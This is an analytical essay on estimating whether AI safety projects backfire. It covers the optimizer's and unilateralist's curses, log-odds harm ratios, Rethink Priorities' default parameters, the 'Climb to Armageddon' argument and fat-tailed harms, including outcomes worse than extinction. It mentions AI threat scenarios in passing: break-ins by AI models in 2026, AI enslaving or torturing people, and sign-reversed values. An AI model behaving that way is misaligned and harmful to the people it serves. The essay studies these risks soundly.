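*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose a decision maker compares three options that are all worth zero. The estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option and believes the estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With thirty options, the expected disappointment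 is about 2.

The problem shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007, after a reader pointed out suspicious figures caused by an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the decision maker picks the best option 98 percent of the time.

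The curse does damage when some projects are harder to assess than others. If all the options are equally good, the funder may be disappointed, but nobody is hurt. Suppose a funder can pay for one of ten projects. One is security work known to remove 0.1 point of risk. The other nine are speculative, and each would actually add 0.1 point. The funder's estimates of these nine are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 point. Each has a 16 percent chance of looking better than the security work, but the chance that at least one does is 79 percent, and the funder will then pick a harmful project. On average, the funder adds about 0.06 point of risk, even though the estimates are unbiased.

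The usual remedy is to distrust surprising estimates and move them towards what projects of that type normally achieve. Statisticians do this with hierarchical Bayesian models, which use the whole group of options to correct each estimate. According to the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used this method, as did a similar paper that the blogger co-wrote, published a year later.

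In the simplest version, with bell curves throughout, the corrected estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m)$$

where $m$ is the average value of such projects, $\tau$ is how much their true values vary, and $s$ is the typical error in estimating them. Suppose the funder believes that speculative projects are worth zero on average and vary by about 0.1 point. With an error of 0.2 point, the funder should keep only a fifth of each estimate. A project then has to look as if it removes 0.5 point before it beats the security work, and the chance of picking a harmful one falls from 79 percent to about 1 percent.

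That is a big improvement, but it depends on the funder's belief about how much the true values of speculative projects vary. A funder who thinks they vary by 0.4 point keeps four-fifths of each estimate and still picks a harmful project about 72 percent of the time. Without a record of how earlier safety projects turned out, the funder has to judge how large the correction should be. Some correction is still better than none, and it should be largest for the projects the funder understands least.

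### Leaving the decision to the greatest optimist

A related problem arises when many people can each start the same project. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia, remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits but hadn't. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the episode to illustrate that when anyone can act alone, the decision falls to whoever has the most optimistic estimate.

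Their model has $N$ people, all of whom want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of an initiative with an independent error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is really harmful and each person has a probability $p$ of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose several research groups independently discover the same way to elicit a dangerous capability from an AI model, and each has to decide whether to publish it. Publication would help both people who build safeguards and people who want to misuse the capability, and the harm would exceed the benefit by one unit. If the groups' errors in estimating this difference follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, each group has a 16 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish.

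| Groups able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Good initiatives seldom go undone, because somebody nearly always sees their value. Suppose that half of all discoveries would do one unit of good if published and half would do one unit of harm. If only one group can publish each discovery, 16 percent of the published ones are harmful, compared with 37 percent if five groups can. The harmful share more than doubles even though the groups are no more careless and the discoveries are no worse.

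The curse can also block good projects. If five AI companies must all agree to a joint safety measure that would do one unit of good, the same arithmetic gives a 58 percent chance that at least one company wrongly refuses. In a Norse story that Bostrom and his coauthors mention, the underworld would have released the god Baldr if everything had wept for him, but one giantess refused.

Talking to the other groups helps, and so does voting. If the five groups in the example agreed to publish only when at least three of them were in favour, the chance of a harmful publication would fall from 58 percent to about 3 percent. Groups that can't confer can each demand a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the values of possible initiatives follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, two groups should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and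 four groups only on an estimate above 1. The thresholds are higher because a group's decision makes a difference only if all the others have decided against acting, and their refusals are evidence against the initiative.

This assumes that the groups' errors are independent. Groups that read the same papers and talk to the same people tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, at least one of ten groups would be no more likely to publish than a single group would, but a vote wouldn't help either.

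Bostrom and colleagues themselves also raise a historical objection, that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that conformity, punishment and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could be real even if other pressures have usually outweighed it. Both points are fair, but neither side has counted the cases.

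*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a more useful way to tell when to worry about the curse. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. The curse matters where no such safeguards exist. Armstrong lists rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

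The unilateralist's curse is a small risk for a safety project that needs the cooperation of a company, a funder and a regulator, and a much larger one for a paper that any of ten groups could put online. Grant applications are exposed to it even though they need approval, because a researcher can apply to one funder after another and needs only one of them to say yes. A funder who likes a risky proposal would benefit from asking who has already turned it down, and why.

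## Models in which harm and benefit differ in size

A harm ratio of exactly 1 would be a coincidence. The level of risk before the project starts can change the ratio, because a low risk can rise further than it can fall.

### Room to help and room to harm

If the probability of catastrophe is $p$, a project can lower it by at most $p$ and raise it by at most $1-p$. When the risk is 10 percent, the best possible project lowers it by 10 percentage points and the worst raises it by 90. These limits are reversed when the risk is 90 percent.

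A project that either removes the risk completely or makes catastrophe certain has a harm ratio of $(1-p)/p$, so its break-even probability is $p$. With a 10 percent risk, the project is worth doing only if it has less than a 10 percent chance of backfiring, because it replaces the existing chance of catastrophe with its own chance of backfiring.

Few projects could go that far in either direction. To compare a moderate reduction in risk with an equal increase, an evaluator needs a scale that still works near the limits. Percentage points don't work there, since no project can cut a 10 percent risk by 15 points.

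Log-odds are one such scale. The odds of a catastrophe are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10 percent risk has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.72, and subtracting 1 divides them by $e$. The probability never reaches 0 or 100 percent, however many steps one takes.

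If the risk starts at 10 percent, one step down lowers the odds to 0.041 and the risk to 3.9 percent. One step up raises the odds to 0.302 and the risk to 23.2 percent. The benefit is 6.1 percentage points and the harm is 13.2, which gives a harm ratio of about 2.2 and a break-even probability of about 32 percent.

| Starting risk | After a step of 1 down | After a step of 1 up | Harm ratio | Break-even probability | Harm ratio for steps of 0.1 |
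|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 2.66 | 27% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 3.9% | 23.2% | 2.17 | 32% | 1.08 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 76.8% | 96.1% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.92 |
| 99% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 0.38 | 73% | 0.91 |

For steps of any size $s$, the harm ratio is

$$r = \frac{(1-p)\,e^{s} + p}{(1-p) + p\,e^{s}}$$

The harm ratio always lies between $e^{-s}$ and $e^{s}$, so a project can't have a harm ratio of 10 in this model unless it could multiply the odds of catastrophe by more than ten. When $s$ is small, the ratio is approximately $1 + (1-2p)s$, which is close to 1 at any level of risk. If the password test can move a 10 percent risk by about 0.1 point, its step $s$ is about 0.011. This gives a harm ratio of 1.009 and a break-even probability of 49.8 percent instead of 50.

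This asymmetry is too small to worry about for a single test, paper or grant, but it matters for actions that could change the risk a lot, such as a treaty or a worldwide ban.

The limits of $p$ and $1-p$ follow from probability, but equal steps in log-odds are a modelling choice. Using Gan's hazard, the chance of catastrophe added up over time, gives different results. If a project either halves or doubles the total hazard, harm exceeds benefit until the starting risk reaches about 62 percent, rather than 50. If it removes or adds a fixed amount of hazard, harm is always smaller than benefit. Starting from 10 percent, removing 0.1 of hazard lowers the risk to 0.5 percent and adding 0.1 raises it to 18.6 percent, for a harm ratio of 0.9. An evaluator who argues from the level of risk has to explain why the project would act on one scale rather than another.

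People who expect disaster sometimes take a related shortcut and worry less about a plan backfiring. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* (2025), a forum post about the proposed ban on AI development associated with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that someone who puts the risk close to 100 percent might reason this way, and leaves open whether they would be right. The log-odds model partly supports them when the plan is drastic. At a risk of 99 percent, a backfire can add at most 1 percentage point, and a plan with log-odds steps of 1 is worth trying even if it has a 70 percent chance of doing harm. But small projects have a harm ratio near 1 at every level of risk, so a pessimist should be about as strict with them as anyone else.

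Risks from other sources don't change the ratio of harm to benefit. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on Rethink Priorities' research, Clatterbuck (2024) relays Toby Ord and David Thorstad's point that avoiding one catastrophe is worth less if others are likely anyway, because the future it secures is shorter. Each percentage point of risk therefore matters less, whether a project removes it or adds it.

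### When backfires are smaller than successes

According to the commenter quoted earlier, the placeholder values in Rethink Priorities' cost-effectiveness tool set harm at 30 percent of the size of benefit. They also include a 97.3 percent chance of no effect and a 70/30 split between good and bad effects.

Other sources are consistent with the commenter's account. In its description of the tool, Rethink Priorities confirms that, by default, AI projects have a "nontrivial chance" of raising the risk. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' launch post, a user complains that spending more than $8 billion buys only a 3 percent chance of success. The user presumably rounded up the 2.7 percent chance of having any effect. The chance of a good effect is about 1.9 percent.

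With these values, the expected value for a harm ratio of $r$ is

$$0.027\,(0.7 - 0.3r)\,B$$

| Harm ratio | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (the placeholder) | $0.016B$ |
| 1 | $0.011B$ |
| 2.33 | 0 |
| 5 | $-0.022B$ |

The project's expected value falls by about a third if harm is assumed to be as large as benefit. The project becomes harmful in expectation only if the placeholder is too low by a factor of nearly eight. This margin is comfortable, but it depends on the 70/30 split. With a 55/45 split, the expected value reaches zero when harm is 1.22 times as large as benefit.

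Clatterbuck's talk presents a set of scenarios by her colleague Laura Duffy. The first uses that 55/45 split, a 20 percent chance of any effect, and a bad effect that is smaller than a good one. If harm is smaller than benefit, any project that is more likely to help than to hurt has a positive expected value before costs. The scenario can't be used as evidence that such projects are good on balance, because its assumptions guarantee that result.

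Clatterbuck also says that projects expected to reduce risk a lot can withstand a decent chance of backfiring, while for more realistic projects the chance and size of a backfire are extremely important. The size of the benefit drops out of the break-even formula, but it matters here because she is comparing the projects with other uses of the money, such as bednets. Suppose the alternative is worth as much as lowering the risk by 1 basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point), the project is sure to have some effect, and the harm ratio is 0.3. If success would lower the risk by 1.5 basis points, the break-even probability of backfire is 26 percent. If it would lower the risk by 10, the break-even probability is 69 percent. Clatterbuck, citing Duffy, says that surveys of researchers in the field typically estimate that effective projects reduce risk by between 0.1 and 10 basis points per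 billion dollars, a range that includes both examples.

The size of the benefit is also very uncertain. A user quotes the tool's estimate of the reduction in risk from a small AI project as between 0.000001 and 0.000055. Moving across that range changes the expected value 55-fold but can't change its sign, while raising the harm ratio from 0.3 to 5 can turn a positive expected value negative.

The 30 percent is a default parameter rather than a finding, and a member of Rethink Priorities' staff told users to put "very little trust" in the defaults. The team had hoped to base them on the best evidence and expert opinion, but had trouble agreeing on values and decided to distance itself from them. Under the defaults, the small AI project and the very large one are also equally likely to backfire if they have an effect. A commenter expected the larger project to be more likely both to succeed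 and to backfire, and the staff member agreed. The tool dates from 2023, and Rethink Priorities has since built a new model for its Cross-Cause Fund.

There are still reasons to expect a project's harm to be smaller than its benefit. People design projects to do good, and a project may be less efficient at doing harm by accident. They can also stop a project if they notice in time that it is doing harm, but they can't withdraw a method once it is published.

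How far these reasons apply depends on the project, but a single default ratio for "an AI project" has to cover every kind. Clatterbuck contrasts protective equipment and air filters, which she can hardly imagine making an extinction-level pandemic more likely, with hunting for dangerous viruses or engineering them in a laboratory. The virus research could be enormously valuable, but it would be very frightening if the results fell into the wrong hands. For AI, she tentatively ranks governance work and evaluations as fairly safe, a pause as riskier because bad actors might get ahead, and designing new agentic capabilities as riskier still. She cautioned her audience against relying heavily on this ranking, and its placement of evaluations seems too favourable given the ways the password test could backfire.

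### The doomed rock climber

In the models so far, a backfire is an accident. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that some safety measures do harm by working as intended. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 2025.

One example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If you refuse, she will break a few bones, but if you give it to her, she may die. Similarly, a safety measure might delay an AI system's failure from this year until a time when the system is more powerful and can do more damage.

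The full argument has four premises:

1. **Certain Failure:** a safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting Worse:** on average, the world ends up in a worse state if AI has more power at the time of its first failure.
3. **Comparison:** you expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if you provide safety than if you don't.
4. **Common Decency:** if you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

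Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second and third premises of their argument concern expectations, so the argument allows for luck. They compare this to falling off a cliff with spikes and pillows scattered at the bottom, where a higher fall sometimes does less damage but is worse on average. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or to maintenance checklists for aircraft, because clean scalpels don't obviously grow more dangerous over time.

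The argument fits the break-even formula neatly. Suppose a measure prevents a failure that would do one unit of damage. If no later failure follows, the benefit is 1. If a later failure does $D$ units of damage, the world is worse off by $D-1$. The harm ratio is therefore $D-1$, and

$$q^* = \frac{1}{D}$$

where the probability of harm is now the chance of the later failure. If that failure would be ten times as bad, the measure is worth taking only if the chance of the failure is below 10 percent. Certain Failure sets the chance at 100 percent, so the measure does harm whenever $D$ is greater than 1, even slightly. Without that premise, somebody has to estimate how likely and how bad the later failure would be.

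### Optimism and the certainty of failure

Optimists reject Certain Failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a longer wait for the next disaster also makes that disaster worse, so having fewer disasters isn't enough. They argue that safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it will.

The paper's first point, *Bottlenecking*, is that safety depends on people who write rules and code, and on devices that cut the power, all of which sometimes fail. The second, the *Perfection Barrier*, is that the last bit of risk is difficult to remove. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, while causing damage takes no such precision. The third, *Equilibrium Fluctuation*, is that even though more powerful AI could help with safety, the balance between growing powers to protect and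 to harm would still vary at random. If Superman and Lex Luthor both keep getting stronger, Luthor needs only a brief lead to do harm, and the later that happens, the worse the harm is.

These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain within a period that matters. If bottlenecks keep the yearly chance of failure from ever falling below 0.1 percent, a failure will come eventually, but the chance of getting through a century without one could still be about 90 percent. If the yearly chance can keep falling, failure might never come. For example, if it starts at 10 percent and halves every year, there is an 81 percent chance of never having a failure.

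A small model shows the difference this makes. Suppose a failure in the first year would do one unit of damage, and each year that a failure comes later, it would do 50% more damage because the AI is more powerful. The chance of failure is the same every year, and safety measures lower it. The danger might continue forever, or it might end after five years because people solve the problem or stop building such systems.

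| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of a failure within five years | Average damage if the danger ends after five years | Average damage if it never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 1.53 | 2 |
| 40% | 92% | 1.64 | 4 |
| 30% | 83% | 1.66 | No limit |
| 20% | 67% | 1.49 | No limit |
| 10% | 41% | 1.00 | No limit |

If the danger never ends, every improvement in safety increases the average damage, as the paper claims. If it ends after five years, small improvements still do harm because they mostly postpone failures, but large ones do good because they often get people through all five years. If the yearly chance of failure starts at 50 percent, safety work has to lower it to about 21 percent before it does more good than harm. However, several small improvements could add up to a large one.

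If damage didn't grow, every reduction in the yearly chance would help in the five-year version. So optimism can be justified without perfect safety, as long as the dangerous period is short enough or the damage grows slowly enough.

### Nets, handles and chalk

Mitigation is meant to limit the damage from failures that will happen anyway. This challenges Getting Worse, because a later failure needn't be worse than an earlier one if protection has improved in the meantime.

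Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral for someone whom an AI system is about to infect, unless it encourages faster AI development. But they doubt that mitigation could contain an AI catastrophe, because it depends on the same fallible people and devices, and because undoing damage is often harder than preventing it. Cancelling a ripple in a pond, for example, takes much finer control than throwing the rock that made it.

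They add that mitigation can make things worse by changing when failures happen. A delay does harm in the same way as chalk. If damage grows at an increasing rate, spreading out the possible dates of failure also raises the expected damage, even when the average date stays the same. In the model above, a failure that is certain to come in the third year does 2.25 units of damage. If it is equally likely to come in the first year or the fifth, the expected damage is 3.03 units. The arithmetic is correct, but mitigation might just as well make the timing less variable, or reduce the damage by more than the change in timing adds.

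Cappelen and colleagues accept that fixing handles to the cliff "could be a great idea", a concession that matters for almost any real project. The handles make a fall less likely, and a climber who does fall can grab them to slow herself. She may therefore hit the ground less hard even if she climbs higher before falling.

So an evaluator has to ask whether a project is more like chalk or more like handles. For the same password test, the answer depends on how the company responds. If the company only fixes the one behaviour that the test revealed and goes on to build a more powerful model, the test has worked like chalk. If the company also restricts which files and passwords its future models can reach, a later failure may do less damage, even in a more powerful model. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that real safety techniques often combine prevention and mitigation, and they leave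 sorting them to later papers.

### The village, the town and the city

The replies that the paper groups as Holism concern what happens after the first failure. One version is that people learn from failures, and learn more from serious ones. The paper argues that if safety makes each climb end worse, repeating the climb only adds to the damage. It acknowledges having no decisive reply to someone who thinks a bad enough first failure would end all climbing, but calls that hope naive.

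Learning could also support the argument against safety, if small failures teach people enough. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 did far less damage than the paper's definition of a failure requires, but KTVU reported that they still led to wider support for caution. Hiding those incidents without fixing their causes would have removed a useful warning. But a measure that prevents harm and records near misses would preserve the warning, so safety does not in itself stop people from learning.

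Another version of Holism is based on the good that AI might do before it fails. The reply is that every possible benefit has a corresponding possible harm. For example, a very powerful AI could cure cancer, but it could also create a horrific virus.

In one version, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it spares 2,000 lives, but it also makes the first attack much bigger, because that attack now hits the town. Someone who judged the choice by the size of the first attack would therefore let the village be destroyed.

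Cappelen and colleagues agree that this would be a mistake, but reply that the later attacks may not be independent of the first. If destroying the village led the town to protect itself, saving the village could lead to more deaths overall. In the example, this would happen if the village's destruction raised the town's chance of escaping by more than about 7 percentage points, since 2,000 is a fifteenth of 30,000. They also suggest that AI that seems safe would attract more funding and so bring disaster sooner. They call the overall effect complicated, which is a much weaker claim than the original conclusion.

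The paper presents Holism as an objection to Comparison, but it seems to be an objection to Getting Worse, the premise that a worse first failure always means a worse world. As the paper describes them, Holists reject that premise but agree that safety makes the first failure worse.

### Which premise carries the argument

The argument depends mostly on Certain Failure, the assumption that AI is certain to fail. Comparison concerns how powerful AI is when it first fails, which is defined only in futures where it does fail. If a measure might prevent failure altogether, its largest benefit lies in the futures that Comparison leaves out. Certain Failure rules out those futures from the start.

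How plausible the premise is depends on what counts as a failure, which Cappelen and colleagues admit is a delicate choice. They also call complete certainty about an AI Armageddon implausible, since a superintelligent system might ignore people as people mostly ignore ants. If "failure" means that final catastrophe, there are no later failures to count, but it is much harder to believe that failure is certain. An AI accident or attack that kills 10,000 people may well be close to inevitable in the long run, but humanity would survive it, so an evaluator would also have to count the later failures, as in the case of the village. It is hard to find a definition that makes both Certain Failure and Getting Worse convincing.

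Two of the three philosophers have examined the chance of escape directly. In a later article, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse four "survival stories". In two of them, AI development reaches a plateau, and in another, AI systems become extremely powerful but share human values. After a critic defended that story, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) restated several challenges to it in *AI Survival Stories*, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Anyone who thinks these stories have a fair chance of coming true has to reject Certain Failure, at least for the final catastrophe, and then the size of $D$ matters.

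A reader who skimmed *AI Safety* and posted it to the forum LessWrong objected that it overlooks the main measure that people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky argue for, a pause or halt in AI development. A halt does not help the climber up the cliff, so it doesn't satisfy Comparison. The objection limits the argument's scope but doesn't refute it. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their conclusion.

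If a measure does let AI keep growing more powerful, its effect depends largely on whether damage has a ceiling. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, then once AI is powerful enough to cause it, postponing the failure adds no damage and gives people more years to live. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a ceiling would limit their argument to AI not yet powerful enough to reach it. They doubt that there is one, because an AI could enslave people and torture them forever. If they are right, $D$ could become so large that a measure would do harm on average even if the chance of a later failure were one in a million.

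## When extreme harms dominate the average

Rare, very large harms can make the average backfire far worse than the typical one. Endless torture by an AI would be an extreme example. How much such harms lower the break-even probability depends on how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger.

### The Pareto distribution

The standard example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. Harm has a minimum size $m$, and the chance that it exceeds some larger size $h$ is

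$$P(H > h) = \left(\frac{m}{h}\right)^a$$

The tail exponent $a$ determines how quickly large harms become rare. A harm above 20 units is a hundredth as likely as one above 2 units when $a = 2$, and a tenth as likely when $a = 1$. The mean harm is $am/(a-1)$ if $a$ is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The median, which half of all backfires exceed, is $m \times 2^{1/a}$.

If the benefit is 1 and the minimum harm is 0.5, the harm ratio equals the mean harm, $r = 0.5a/(a-1)$. The usual formula then gives the break-even probability.

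| Tail exponent ($a$) | Median harm | Mean harm | Share of the mean from the worst 1% of backfires | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 5% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.5 | 22% | 40% |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 5.5 | 66% | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite | – | 0% |

As the exponent falls from 3 to 1.1, the median harm rises by about half, while the break-even probability falls by nearly three-quarters. At every exponent in the table, at least half of all backfires do no more harm than a success does good. An evaluator who considers only typical backfires would barely notice the difference between the first and fourth rows.

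Even a record of past backfires would be of limited help. At an exponent of 1.1, more than half of the average harm comes from the worst one in a thousand backfires, and a sample of a hundred would have only about a 10 percent chance of including even one of these. If harms follow a Pareto distribution, the smaller ones can be used to estimate the exponent, but only roughly. With a hundred cases, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.2, which would put the break-even probability anywhere from zero to 25 percent. This also assumes that the largest harms follow the same pattern as the small ones, which a hundred small cases can't test.

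### Capping the harm

A break-even probability of zero means that no project with any chance of backfiring is worth doing. Few people would accept that, and there is an obvious way out. The infinite average includes harms larger than anything that could happen, so an evaluator can set a maximum and count every larger harm as exactly that size. If the cap is $K$ times the minimum and the exponent is 1, the mean harm is

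$$m\,(1 + \ln K)$$

| Tail exponent | Break-even, cap of 1,000 times the minimum | Break-even, cap of 1,000,000 times | Break-even, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.1 | 25% | 19% | 15% |
| 1 | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 0% |

At an exponent of 1, harms ten times as large are a tenth as likely, so every tenfold increase in the cap adds the same amount to the average, about 1.15 in this example. The threshold falls slowly as the cap rises, reaching 1 percent only when the cap is a number with 86 digits. An evaluator whose cap is a thousand times too low would use a threshold of 20 percent instead of 12 percent, a serious but not absurd mistake. With an exponent of 0.5, the same error changes the threshold by a factor of about 30, so the choice of cap almost determines the answer.

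If harm is measured in percentage points of catastrophe probability, it is capped because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and the password test would remove 0.1 point if it helped. The smallest backfire in the example adds 0.05 point, and the largest possible one adds 90 points, 1,800 times as much. At an exponent of 1, the break-even probability is about 19 percent.

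For a project that could remove only 0.0001 point, the same limit of 90 points is 1.8 million times the smallest backfire, and the threshold drops to about 11 percent. A stricter test for a tiny project seems odd. It results from assuming that even a tiny project could make catastrophe certain. A much lower limit would be more sensible for most small projects.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

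The free cap works only if every catastrophe is equally bad. If some outcomes are worse than extinction, the harm can exceed 100 points' worth. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale are about as serious and as probable as extinction. Rethink Priorities' cost-effectiveness tool covers extinction and smaller catastrophes but no other outcomes as bad as extinction, according to a staff member's comment on the launch post.

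Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that a "near miss", an almost successful attempt to give an AI human values, could be worse than a complete failure. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no particular reason to fill the universe with creatures like us, but one that has nearly learned what people care about might create a vast number of them and get something important wrong.

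In one of his examples, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its idea of happiness is slightly off, so it creates minds with severe depression or schizophrenia. In another, which he calls a toy example and hopes is unrealistic, the AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign and it tries to make the world as bad as possible by human standards. He also gives a small real case of a reversed instruction from 2016, when hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A colleague meant to call the email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which let the hackers in, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

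Tomasik then does a calculation for people who mainly want to reduce suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that opposed suffering could remove at most that millionth, while an AI with those values reversed would produce the maximum. If the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, giving the AI these values does harm on average. This is the earlier result for a project that either removes a risk completely or makes the worst outcome certain, with a starting level of one in a million instead of 10 percent. People who only want more of something rare, such as happiness, would lose much less from a reversal, because there would have been little of it anyway.

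He also describes how this risk might change as people do more alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A near miss is very unlikely with no such research, because nobody is aiming at human values, and with perfect research the AI hits that target. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower it depending on how far the field has come.

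Most of the replies come from Tomasik himself. Engineers can guard against sign errors with error-correcting memory, sanity checks, and separate teams that each write down the goal. A near miss might also involve less suffering than a complete miss. An AI with slightly wrong values may still avoid causing the worst agony, while the paperclip maker would simulate creatures in pain if that were useful to it. Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic and says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion on whether near misses are the greater danger.

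The title of *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure* suggests another reply. If a well-built AI could prevent astronomical suffering, a successful alignment project would sometimes avert outcomes worse than extinction, so its benefits could be extreme too. A project can also work directly on preventing the worst outcomes. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) argues that avoiding a set of bad outcomes is easier than achieving one very specific good one. Tomasik similarly thinks that research on avoiding near misses would do more than raising or lowering the total amount of alignment research.

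None of these checks would catch the problem that *The moral blind spot in AI governance* describes, in which engineers align AI with the values people have now. If those values give too little weight to suffering, the AI could expand present-day cruelty and make it permanent.

How much this lowers the threshold depends on how much worse than extinction the outcome is. Suppose a project removes 1 point of extinction risk if it helps. If it backfires, it adds 1 point of extinction risk and 0.01 point of the risk of something $W$ times as bad. The harm ratio is then $1 + 0.01W$. If $W$ is 1, the break-even probability of backfiring is just under 50 percent. At 100 it is 33 percent, and at 10,000 it is about 1 percent. The size of $W$ is partly a moral judgment about how much suffering it would take to make a world worse than an empty one, so two evaluators could agree on every probability and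 still disagree about whether to fund the project.

The near-miss argument mainly concerns work that gives AI systems detailed human goals. Better computer security, or a test that counts stolen passwords, probably wouldn't make a reversed sign much more likely. For these projects, the evaluator could reasonably leave $W$ out of the calculation or give it a tiny probability.

### When simulations disagree about the sign

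Harms and benefits both have fat tails if a project might save or destroy a very large future. Rethink Priorities' tool estimates the value of such a project by averaging the results from 150,000 random combinations of inputs. Rethink Priorities reports that when users allow for a long future, this average swings between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilizes only after billions of samples.

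The instability comes from the size of the future. In the model, our descendants eventually spread through space at a constant speed in every direction. Spreading ten times as fast lets them fill a thousand times the volume, and because their civilisation keeps growing, lasting ten times as long gives them roughly ten thousand times as many total years of life. The project changes nothing in most samples, and among the few where it matters, the one with the fastest and longest expansion can outweigh all the others combined.

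Derek Shiller, who wrote Rethink Priorities' description of the tool, explained that when results vary enough, the average takes the sign of the most extreme value. So if projects backfire in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of the runs will have a negative average.

It would be easy to conclude that the project has a one-in-four chance of a negative expected value, or that its expected value is unknown. Neither follows. Take Shiller's quarter and suppose that good and bad effects are equally large on average, with a mean size of $S$. The expected value is

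$$0.75S - 0.25S = 0.5S$$

which is positive, and one can work it out without drawing any samples. A simulation with too few samples will still give a negative answer about one time in four. Similarly, someone who buys a hundred lottery tickets will probably find that none of them wins the jackpot, but that doesn't mean the jackpot adds nothing to the value of a ticket. Rethink Priorities makes the same distinction and denies that the expected value is unknowable. The swings do show how little anybody can predict about the actual result of a single project.

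A reader asked why the tool used random samples when it could perhaps calculate the average directly. The developers answered that sampling let them change the model more freely. A contractor who had helped build the tool later wrote code for direct calculation in his spare time, but he hadn't tried running the whole model on it.

Direct calculation would fix the sampling problem but leave the harder question of which extreme values to allow. Another reader pointed out that people tend to give similar probabilities to a future with $10^{50}$ lives and one with $10^{70}$, even though the second may be astronomically less likely. Under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, a future of at least $10^{70}$ lives is $10^{20}$ times less likely than one of at least $10^{50}$, which exactly offsets its greater size. A distribution that treats every order of magnitude as equally likely needs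 an upper limit, which would largely determine the average. One of the tool's developers guessed that the expected value of surviving into the far future is infinite, "if it isn't undefined". If so, the average of even billions of samples would converge only because someone had put limits into the model.

A project's threshold falls when harm has a fatter tail than benefit. A huge future does not by itself lower the threshold. If it multiplies the benefit of preventing extinction and the harm of causing it by the same amount, it cancels out of the harm ratio. Suppose harm and benefit both follow Pareto distributions with a minimum of 0.5, and harm has an exponent of 1.1. The break-even probability is 50 percent if benefit also has an exponent of 1.1, and 21 percent if benefit has an exponent of 1.5. It was 15 percent in the earlier example, where only harm had a tail. Someone who worries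 about the extreme ways a project could go wrong should therefore spend as much effort on the extreme ways it could go right before settling on a threshold.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

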